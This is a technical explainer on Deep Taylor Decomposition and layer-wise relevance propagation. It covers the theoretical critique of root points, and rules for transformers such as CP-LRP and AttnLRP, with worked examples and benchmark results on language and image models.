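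R_i = ∂f/∂x_i · (x_i − x̃_i)

With the root point at zero, this is Gradient×Input. Other constant root points change only the second factor. In the small network, the root point (0, 0) gives relevances of 8 and −1, which add up to 7, while the reference point (1, 1), on the edge of the same region, gives 4 and 0. The second pair adds up to only 4 because the score at (1, 1) is already 3. The paper's general formula has an extra term for this remainder.

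This result undercuts one motive for DTD, which was to find something more stable than the gradient. With fixed root points, the expansion uses the gradient and can jump wherever the gradient jumps. Sixt and Landgraf argue that one fixed root point per region would be a reasonable choice, since a program would then have to search for a root point only once in each region. The definition does not require the root points of neighbouring regions to match.

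### Root points that move with the input

The z-plus rule escapes this result because its root points generally depend on the values being explained. In that case the derivative of R_i has a second part:

∂R_i/∂x_k = Σ_j ∂R_j/∂x_i · (∂x_i/∂x_k − ∂x̃_i/∂x_k)

The term ∂x_i/∂x_k is 1 if i and k are the same neuron and 0 otherwise. The last term describes how the root point moves when the values change. The theory does not specify this movement, so someone can choose the term freely and alter the relevances in the layers below.

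A network with two inputs shows the effect. Its hidden neurons are h_1 = max(0, x_1) and h_2 = max(0, x_2), and its output is f = max(0, h_1 + h_2 − 1). For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Any non-negative pair of hidden values that adds up to 1 is a root of the output neuron. If we choose the root (0.2, 0.8), the hidden neurons receive relevances of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

To carry the decomposition through to the inputs, we also have to specify the root point for slightly different hidden values. The table compares two ways to do this. Both give the root point (0.2, 0.8) at the actual input, so the hidden relevances are the same.

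| | Fixed root point | Moving root point |
|---|---|---|
| Root point for hidden values (h_1, h_2) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2 + h_1 − h_2, 0.8 − h_1 + h_2) |
| Relevance of h_1 as a function | h_1 − 0.2 | h_2 − 0.2 |
| Relevance of h_2 as a function | h_2 − 0.8 | h_1 − 0.8 |
| Relevance of x_1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Relevance of x_2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last two rows come from expanding each hidden neuron's relevance at its nearest root. These roots all lie inside the linear region, the expansions are exact, and both maps are non-negative and add up to the score. Yet the moving root point reverses the explanation. It assigns all of h_1's relevance to x_2, which has no connection to h_1.

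The example matters because the definition of DTD permits this root point, even though nobody would choose it in practice. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this freedom with Shapley values, a method from game theory that is the only attribution method to satisfy a certain set of four axioms. DTD has no comparable axioms that determine a single answer.

The developers had noticed that very different maps can conserve the score and contain no negative values, which is a version of this problem. Montavon and colleagues thought it impossible to list every property a good map should have, and relied on the choice of algorithm to supply the rest implicitly. The objection is that this only replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a root point.

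### The constant factor

The z-plus rule never assigns relevance to an unconnected input, because its derivation treats the factor c_i in R_i = x_i c_i as constant and so leaves out the movement of the root point. The rule therefore approximates the recursive theory, and its accuracy depends on how much c_i changes.

In the two-input example, the z-plus search lowers both hidden values in the same proportion. The relevance of h_1 is then h_1 times the factor 1 − 1/(h_1 + h_2). This factor falls from 0.5 at the actual input to 0 as x_1 falls to zero, where the relevance of h_1 vanishes. Because the factor also depends on h_2, a strict Taylor expansion could send some of this relevance to x_2. The relevance function is also curved, so a first-order expansion would not be exact even inside the linear region.

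Wider layers make the approximation much better. If 1,000 hidden neurons with a value of 1 feed an output neuron with a bias of −500, the factor is again 0.5. Switching off one of them lowers the factor only to 0.4995. This supports the developers' argument that each neuron is only one term among many. The argument is weaker when neurons share inputs, because the search that switches off one neuron also changes the others. If half of the 1,000 neurons switched off together, the factor would fall to zero.

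Sixt and Landgraf rule out a factor that is constant for all inputs, since changing the input can change the output completely. They allow that it might be approximately constant locally if the root points stay in the same linear region, but no step in the derivation keeps them there.

### Zero as a root point, and smooth activations

The original paper required biases to be zero or negative, partly so that an input of all zeros would be a root of the network. Such an input does have a score of zero, but it can still be an invalid expansion point. Consider the neuron max(0, x − 1) at x = 3, which outputs 2. At x = 0 the neuron is off and its gradient is 0, so an expansion there assigns no relevance. Using the gradient of the active side instead gives a relevance of 3, which exceeds the output by the size of the bias. The nearest valid root is at x = 1.

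When all biases are zero, the problem disappears, because one can instead expand at the input multiplied by a tiny positive number. This argument fails when biases are strictly negative, which the original conditions allow.

Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, removes the linear regions, so in principle one could expand around any point. But a first-order expansion of a curved function is inexact, and an accurate approximation may need a great many higher-order terms.

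Repeating the expansion compounds the problem, because the relevance that one layer passes down already contains a derivative, taken at a root point that may move with the input. Expanding this relevance in the next layer means differentiating it again, which brings in a second derivative. Sixt and Landgraf show that a network with n layers leads to derivatives of order n, whose combined behaviour nobody has worked out. They note that the higher-order terms also remain in LSTMs and transformers.

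### Testing the root points

Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three ReLU layers to check whether the Deep Taylor rules meet the linear-region condition in practice. The input and every layer had ten dimensions, the weights were random and the biases were zero or negative. They did not train the network, because a single counterexample refutes a general guarantee. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1, computed the root points explicitly and compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input.

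If the condition held, every root point would have the same gradient as the input. None of the four rules tested (LRP-0, LRP-gamma, w-squared and z-plus) achieved this. For LRP-gamma with a gamma of 1, only 38.7 percent of the root points had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85 percent gave exactly the same network output. Moving from the input to a point with the same output removes none of the score, so such a point cannot explain the score.

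The test checks only whether the gradients are equal, so it can miss a point that has the right gradient but lies in a separate region. It can also count valid points as failures. For example, in the one-input network above, the root point 0 gives an exact expansion for the first neuron, but the whole network's gradient at 0 differs from its gradient at the input.

In the derivation, the search lowers a neuron's pre-activation to zero, but in the printed pseudocode it lowers the pre-activation by an amount equal to the neuron's relevance, which leads to the same point only if the factor c_j is 1. The relevances are the same either way, so the researchers' check against Captum, a software library with its own implementation of DTD, could not have exposed the difference. If their program follows the pseudocode, some of the points they tested in the lower layers were not the theory's root points.

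These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they do not restore the guarantee, since no part of the derivation enforces the condition. The experiment also leaves open how much the violations matter. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they have more regions. However, *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found that, in VGG and residual networks trained on small photographs, the density of linear regions is a poor measure of how nonlinear a network effectively is. Neighbouring regions can have similar gradients, in which case a root point just across a border causes only a small error. Settling this would require measuring the error of each expansion in trained networks, as well as how often the root points cross a border.

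### Attempts to repair or replace the foundation

One way to reduce the freedom in DTD is to learn the root points from data, as PatternAttribution does (Kindermans et al., 2018). *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains why this works in a linear model. A suppressor is an input that carries no information about the target but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

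Suppose the first input is a signal of 1 plus noise of 2, the second is the noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The inputs are then 3 and 2, and the output is 1. Gradient×Input assigns relevances of 3 and −2. If the root point is the noise, (2, 2), the relevances are 1 and 0, so only the input that contains the signal receives relevance. A linear model has a single linear region, so this expansion is valid for any root point.

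The repair does not extend easily to deep networks. The same paper repeats the objection that, in more complex settings, DTD can yield almost any explanation depending on the choice of root points. Sixt and colleagues also found that PatternAttribution maps do not depend on the parameters of the later layers, so learning the root points did not remove the insensitivity that prompted the theoretical critique.

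Sixt and Landgraf see no way to fix DTD. They recommend instead measuring how much information a program can delete from the input without changing the output, or using generative models to show how the input would have to change for the network to predict a different class. Where a simpler model performs about as well, they suggest using that. Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 paper keeps relevance propagation but describes it through optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible.

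Other researchers continue to use DTD as a framework for designing rules. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), which attributes predictions to different kinds of sensor data, treats the root point and the division of the bias among the inputs as open design choices. In its formulation, the bias includes everything the first-order terms do not capture, so a poor root point produces a large bias. The paper observes that earlier LRP studies typically replaced the derivative of an activation function with 1 to conserve relevance. The value 1 is chosen to give the map this property, regardless of the derivative at a root point.

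### What the objections leave standing

Some presentations of DTD make weaker claims than the ones its critics attack. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* starts from a decomposition it presents as correct for single neurons, then extends it to more layers, aiming to deviate from it as little as possible. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues write that LRP corresponds to a Deep Taylor Decomposition "in some cases". On this reading, DTD is a way to generate plausible rules and doesn't require a proof that every step is exact.

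DTD has been productive in that role. For example, Kobayashi and colleagues used it to derive a rule for the squared reconstruction error of an autoencoder. This rule is well justified because the squared error is quadratic, so a second-order expansion is exact at any distance and the linear-region condition is not needed. The doubts apply only to the z-plus steps that carry this relevance down through the network.

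Many properties of the rules do not depend on Taylor's theorem. Conservation under z-plus and the bounds that Binder and colleagues proved for positive rules follow from the fractions alone, and the validity of their measurements of how fast averaged maps settle does not depend on how z-plus was derived.

After the critique, the derivation can no longer serve as evidence that a map is right. The critique also weakens the argument of Samek and colleagues that the link to reference points makes the rules of a composite less arbitrary, because having a root point is a very weak recommendation if almost any explanation has one. Evidence that a map is right has to come from testing the maps, and the results can contradict the theory's original default of z-plus in every layer above the first. For example, after z-plus did worse than LRP-epsilon in the tests in *Graph neural network explanations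 reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, the researchers used LRP-epsilon for the rest of their study.

Two of the objections, the jumps in LRP-0 maps and the class insensitivity of z-plus, concern the rules themselves, and a better derivation would remove neither. Sixt and Landgraf connect the insensitivity to the theory because the non-negative fractions that make the maps for different classes converge come from a particular choice of root point, and no principle in DTD rules out that choice.

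## What changes in transformers and large language models

Researchers developed the z-plus rule and most of its alternatives for networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, also multiply computed values together and rescale them, so LRP needs additional rules. The best-known set comes from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which combines Taylor expansions with LRP-epsilon.

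A transformer for text works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector. Its attention layers let the tokens exchange information. For every token, such a layer computes a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score s_i for how much the first token should take from the second. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights A_i, which are positive and add up to one:

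A_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. For example, if the scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are 3 and −1 (single numbers here, for simplicity), the output is 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 1 = 2.52.

A skip connection adds the attention layer's output to the token's vector, and layer normalisation rescales the vector. Between the attention layers, ordinary layers of weighted sums and activation functions process each token separately.

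### Why the z-plus argument does not carry over

The z-plus rule is derived for non-negative inputs, but the components of a token's vector can have either sign. For such inputs, the original Deep Taylor theory prescribes the w-squared rule, which ignores the input values. One can still use a version of z-plus that selects positive contributions instead of positive weights, and the fractions of relevance it assigns still lie between 0 and 1.

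The activation functions cause more trouble. Many transformers use GELU or SiLU, smooth variants of ReLU that give slightly negative outputs for negative inputs. A GELU neuron with a pre-activation of −1 outputs −0.16, so it can have relevance to pass on. The z-plus rule would give all of that relevance to the inputs that raised the pre-activation, even though the pre-activation ended up negative.

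Attention adds a difficulty that ReLU networks do not have, because both the attention weights and the values depend on the input. If a rule treats the weights as fixed when assigning relevance to the values, and the values as fixed when assigning relevance to the weights, it distributes the same relevance twice. In the example, the values and the attention weights would each receive 2.52. Achtibat and colleagues prove that both LRP-epsilon and z-plus violate conservation when applied to the product of attention weights and values, and they list an earlier transformer method that used z-plus there.

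The softmax also has no root point, because its outputs are always positive. Even when all N scores are zero, each output is 1/N. A Deep Taylor search for scores that bring an attention weight to zero would therefore never end.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

CP-LRP (conservative propagation), proposed by Ali and colleagues in 2022, holds the attention weights constant during the backward pass. The attention output is then an ordinary weighted sum of the values, so LRP-0 can divide the relevance among them without double counting. CP-LRP also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as constant, which prevents the relevance collapse that Ali and colleagues had found there.

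Under CP-LRP, queries and keys receive no relevance. The explanation can show which values mattered, but not why the model attended to those tokens.

AttnLRP includes the queries and keys. It gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value, which agrees with the Shapley value of a product when the baseline is zero. It then passes the attention weights' share through the softmax with a rule from a first-order Taylor expansion:

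R(s_i) = s_i · (R(A_i) − A_i · Σ_k R(A_k))

A second half-and-half split divides the relevance of each score between the query and the key. For the weighted sums, AttnLRP uses LRP-epsilon with a small epsilon. For layer normalisation, it arrives at the same treatment as CP-LRP, this time from a Taylor expansion around zero. In the two-token example, starting with a relevance of 2.52, the methods compare as follows:

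| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first token | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Value of the second token | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Score of the first token | 0 | 0.42 |
| Score of the second token | 0 | 0 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 0 | 0.84 |
| Total | 2.52 | 2.52 |

The softmax absorbs a third of the relevance, even with epsilon at zero. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by arguing that the softmax behaves as if it had a bias, since its output is nonzero when its inputs are zero, and they assign the absorbed relevance to that bias. If the token relevances in a transformer add up to less than the output score, the softmax layers are therefore a more likely cause than epsilon, which absorbs a negligible amount at the settings AttnLRP recommends.

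Relevance can also grow here. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the scores would receive relevance of 2.52 and −2.10 instead of 0.42 and 0. The total would still be 0.42 because the larger values partly cancel.

AttnLRP expands the softmax around the actual scores, so this step is the same as Gradient×Input. The method therefore uses Deep Taylor Decomposition in a broad sense, to turn a nonlinear operation into a linear one plus a bias. Deep Taylor Decomposition does not require this reference point, so the case for the rule depends mainly on its numerical behaviour and on test results.

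### Why earlier rules exploded

Several earlier methods enforced exact conservation at the softmax. Some passed the relevance of each attention weight straight to its score, and one divided the bias's relevance equally among the scores. Achtibat and colleagues compared the earlier rules with AttnLRP and CP-LRP on a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest. The relevances lay between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but reached magnitudes of 10^15 under the earlier rules, whose heatmaps looked like random noise.

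LRP-0 can produce very large relevances when a score close to zero receives substantial relevance. Suppose a score of 0.001 is the sum of two contributions, 2 and −1.999, and an earlier rule assigns it a relevance of 0.5. The next LRP-0 step divides by 0.001 and gives the contributions relevances of 1,000 and −999.5. In a ReLU network, a neuron with an output of 0.001 would have proportionally little relevance, so the relevances of its contributions would stay moderate.

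Small denominators can make relevance explode in these methods. A tiny epsilon cannot prevent this, and a larger one would limit it only by absorbing relevance. AttnLRP prevents the explosion because its softmax rule multiplies the relevance by the score. A score of 0.001 then receives very little relevance, so the small denominator below it is harmless.

### How the two schemes compare

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on an image transformer, Llama 2 7B and two models that answer questions about a text. For the first two, they masked parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For the question-answering models, they measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer. Higher scores are better on both measures.

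| Method | Image transformer | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, answers | Flan-T5-XL, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-gamma | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The treatment of attention hardly mattered for the image transformer. AttnLRP uses LRP-gamma for the weighted sums in that model, and CP-LRP performed almost as well once it used the same rule. Achtibat and colleagues found visible noise in image transformers but none in language models, so they kept LRP-epsilon for text. They suspect the difference is partly due to the discrete nature of text.

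Their version of LRP-gamma boosts negative contributions when the pre-activation is negative, which prevents the zero denominators that the original rule can produce in that case. With a gamma of 0.25 and contributions of 4 and −5, the denominator is zero under the original rule and −1 − 1.25 = −2.25 under the new one. Gamma still needs tuning for each image model.

The treatment of attention made the largest difference in Mixtral 8x7B, where AttnLRP's accuracy was 46 percentage points higher. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses a softmax to select which subnetworks process each token, so it has more softmaxes and products than a standard transformer. In Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, the advantage was 3 points.

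### LRP without division

In ReLU networks, LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input because each denominator cancels against the neuron's relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, a study from February 2025, extends this result to transformers. The denominators of the weighted sums cancel in the same way, so a program can handle these layers by ordinary backpropagation. Most other operations need changes, because their true derivatives do not produce LRP's relevances. The researchers therefore rewrite these operations so that the output stays the same while the program treats one part as a constant when it computes derivatives:

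| Operation | Part treated as constant |
|---|---|
| Activation function a(z) | The ratio a(z)/z |
| Attention weight times value, CP-LRP | The attention weight |
| Attention weight times value, AttnLRP | Half of the product |
| Layer normalisation | The standard deviation |

The softmax can keep its true derivative, which already gives the AttnLRP rule. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the input gives the relevances, so the study calls the method a modified Gradient×Input.

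The ratio a(z)/z still involves a division, but this is harmless for the usual activation functions. GELU and SiLU multiply z by a number between 0 and 1, and the ratio is that number. With a sigmoid, the ratio would grow without limit as z approaches zero, the failure Ancona and colleagues had described for older networks.

The researchers conclude that modified Gradient×Input has an advantage over explicit LRP-epsilon because the latter needs a nonzero epsilon. They call epsilon's value "kind of arbitrary" and warn that it can add noise or dampen the explanation, especially where the denominator is small. They also prove that a similar rewriting gives the z-plus rule.

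This weakens the numerical case for both sides of the dispute, because avoiding small denominators requires neither an epsilon nor a rule restricted to positive contributions. The argument for epsilon as a noise filter still holds, since a method without epsilon does not filter noise. The lack of filtering seems to matter little in language models, where Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise to remove.

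Biases still absorb some of the relevance, so the study recommends checking the code by setting them all to zero. The token relevances should then add up exactly to the explained score.

The new form also computed AttnLRP relevances 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software on two kinds of graphics processor. Other researchers have adopted it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), for example, uses it to score the inputs of a forecasting network and describes it as equivalent to LRP-epsilon up to a rescaling of each layer. This is accurate only when epsilon is negligible, because a larger epsilon rescales each neuron differently.

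### Finding the subject of a verb

The researchers compared the methods on a benchmark they built from about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, a model must choose "are" because "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Every sentence has at least one such misleading noun between subject and verb.

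Each relevance map explained the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong forms of the verb. A good map should point to the subject, which a parsing program had identified. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-ranked tokens belonged to the subject, counting only sentences in which the model chose the right form. LRP here means CP-LRP.

| Model | Layers | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient×Input | Random ranking |
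|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million parameters | 12 | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large, 340 million | 24 | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million | 12 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 48 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 28 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

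Random rankings do worse on BERT because its input is the whole sentence, about 30 tokens on average, whereas the input to GPT-2 and Llama is only the tokens before the verb, about 11 on average.

Both LRP methods were far more accurate than Gradient×Input, which did slightly worse than a random ranking on the smaller GPT-2 and only moderately better than random on the larger GPT-2 and on Llama. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. ALTI-Logit, a decomposition method that does not trace relevance back through the layers between the attention layers, was the most accurate on GPT-2 but less accurate than AttnLRP on Llama. The researchers could not explain why the ranking depended on the model family even though the model architectures are similar.

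Depth has no consistent effect in these results. Accuracy fell from the smaller to the larger BERT, but rose from the 12-layer to the 48-layer GPT-2, the deepest model tested. The fall on BERT is probably not specific to LRP, because the plain gradient's accuracy fell even further, from 0.775 to 0.555. On Llama, AttnLRP's top-two accuracy held steady, but two other measures declined slightly, including the share of positive relevance on the subject, which fell from 38.7 to 36.4 percent.

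The researchers computed LRP without epsilon, and their results show that LRP maps can remain useful through 48 layers in that form. The results provide little evidence about whether a sizeable epsilon makes relevance fade.

The researchers report that numerical precision also had almost no effect on the scores. They used high-precision arithmetic for every model except the larger Llama, for which they used bfloat16, a compact format that stores only two or three significant digits. Transformers therefore don't necessarily have the overflow and rounding problems that developers reported for some image networks.

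### When grouping changes the explanation

AttnLRP's half-and-half split has a fault of its own. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, a paper from October 2025, demonstrates it with the function x_1 · x_2 · x_3 and inputs of 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24. A network can compute this product in two ways:

| Order of multiplication | x_1 = 2 | x_2 = 3 | x_3 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
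| (x_1 x_2) x_3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x_1 (x_2 x_3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, x_3 receives half of 24, and the other two inputs divide the rest. In the second row, x_1 receives the larger share. Both rows conserve the score, but the two networks compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance.

Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so each input has a leave-one-out score of 24. Gradient×Input would give the same scores. These scores treat the inputs equally but add up to 72, so no conserving rule could reproduce them. Applying AttnLRP's product rule to all three factors at once would give each input 8, which conserves relevance and doesn't depend on how the factors are grouped. The researchers suggest a similar remedy for attention, treating larger blocks of operations as a single step.

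They checked the effect on a small network that recognises handwritten digits using linear attention, which omits the softmax and so allows the matrices to be multiplied in either order. The AttnLRP maps for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79, and neither correlated with the leave-one-out scores. Standard attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, so the experiment does not show how much the fault matters in ordinary language models.

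A second experiment used BERT-base to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers removed one token at a time, recorded the change in the model's score and correlated these changes with the relevances. They also measured the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. Higher values are better for both measures.

| Method | Correlation, short texts | Gap, short texts | Correlation, long texts | Gap, long texts |
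|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On the short texts, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. The improvement came mainly from not passing relevance through the softmax in the middle and later layers. The researchers attribute AttnLRP's errors partly to the Taylor expansion. If several attention scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly even and small changes have little effect, but removing a token can change the output substantially.

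Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, though. On long reviews (last row), its ranking produced a gap less than half as large as either LRP method's. A long review often repeats its verdict, so removing one favourable word may have no effect even if removing ten changes the classification. The correlation of 0.52 is good evidence that CP-LRP better predicts the effect of removing single words from short texts, but not that it is the better explanation in general, since AttnLRP had the larger gap on those same texts.

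### Relevance that belongs to position

Attention by itself does not register the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector P to each token's vector E at the input. *Revisiting LRP*, which proved that conservation fails if one ignores these vectors, divides the relevance between them with LRP-epsilon:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R

If a component is the sum of 0.3 from the token and 0.2 from the position, the position receives 40 percent of that component's relevance. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. For these models, the method builds on AttnLRP and assigns relevance to the rotation in every layer.

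The improvements in accuracy were mostly modest. One test measured how well the model's output held up as the researchers added or removed tokens in the order given by the relevance map. On Llama 2 7B with film reviews, the score rose from 0.779 for AttnLRP to 0.796. On Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next token. The relevance of positions alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, above AttnLRP's 0.365, so the part that earlier methods discarded contained useful information.

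The finished maps do not conserve the model's output score, however, because the method obtains one number per token by adding up only the positive relevances, across all the layers in which position enters. Without this step, the method scored 0.759 on Llama 2 7B, below AttnLRP. Its improvement over AttnLRP therefore depended on dropping the conservation that had guided the design of its rules.

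DynamicLRP, software by Lee and Millan Arias, applies rules to individual mathematical operations and conserves relevance at each one by design. In their question-answering tests, the highest-ranked token lay inside the correct answer in 93.7 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1 percent for Flan-T5-large. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a masking test, while Gradient×Input scored about zero. Lee and Millan Arias used LRP-gamma in that test and skipped the softmax, which fits the earlier finding that the softmax rule adds little in image transformers.

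DynamicLRP needs no model-specific code, so researchers could apply it to new architectures without waiting for someone to derive rules. The software handled every operation in Llama 3.2 1B, but this doesn't show that it explains the model correctly, and the largest model in the accuracy tests on text had 780 million parameters.

### Larger models

Mixtral 8x7B is the largest model in any of these comparisons. More recent work has applied AttnLRP in practice to models of about seven or eight billion parameters. Allouche and Keshet use it to compute relevances in their method for steering models towards the evidence in an image. The method improved answers to yes-or-no questions and reduced invented objects in image captions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of sentences mentioning an object that was not in the picture fell from 52 to 42.7 percent, although the captions also mentioned slightly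 fewer of the objects that were there. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share fell from 25.6 to 21.2 percent, and the captions did not mention fewer of the objects that were there.

This kind of intervention tests relevance differently from a masking experiment. Shifting the relevances towards the image made the model's captions more accurate, which should not have happened if the relevances were unrelated to how the model used the image. But the method needs only the broad direction to be right, so its success does not establish that each token's relevance is correct.
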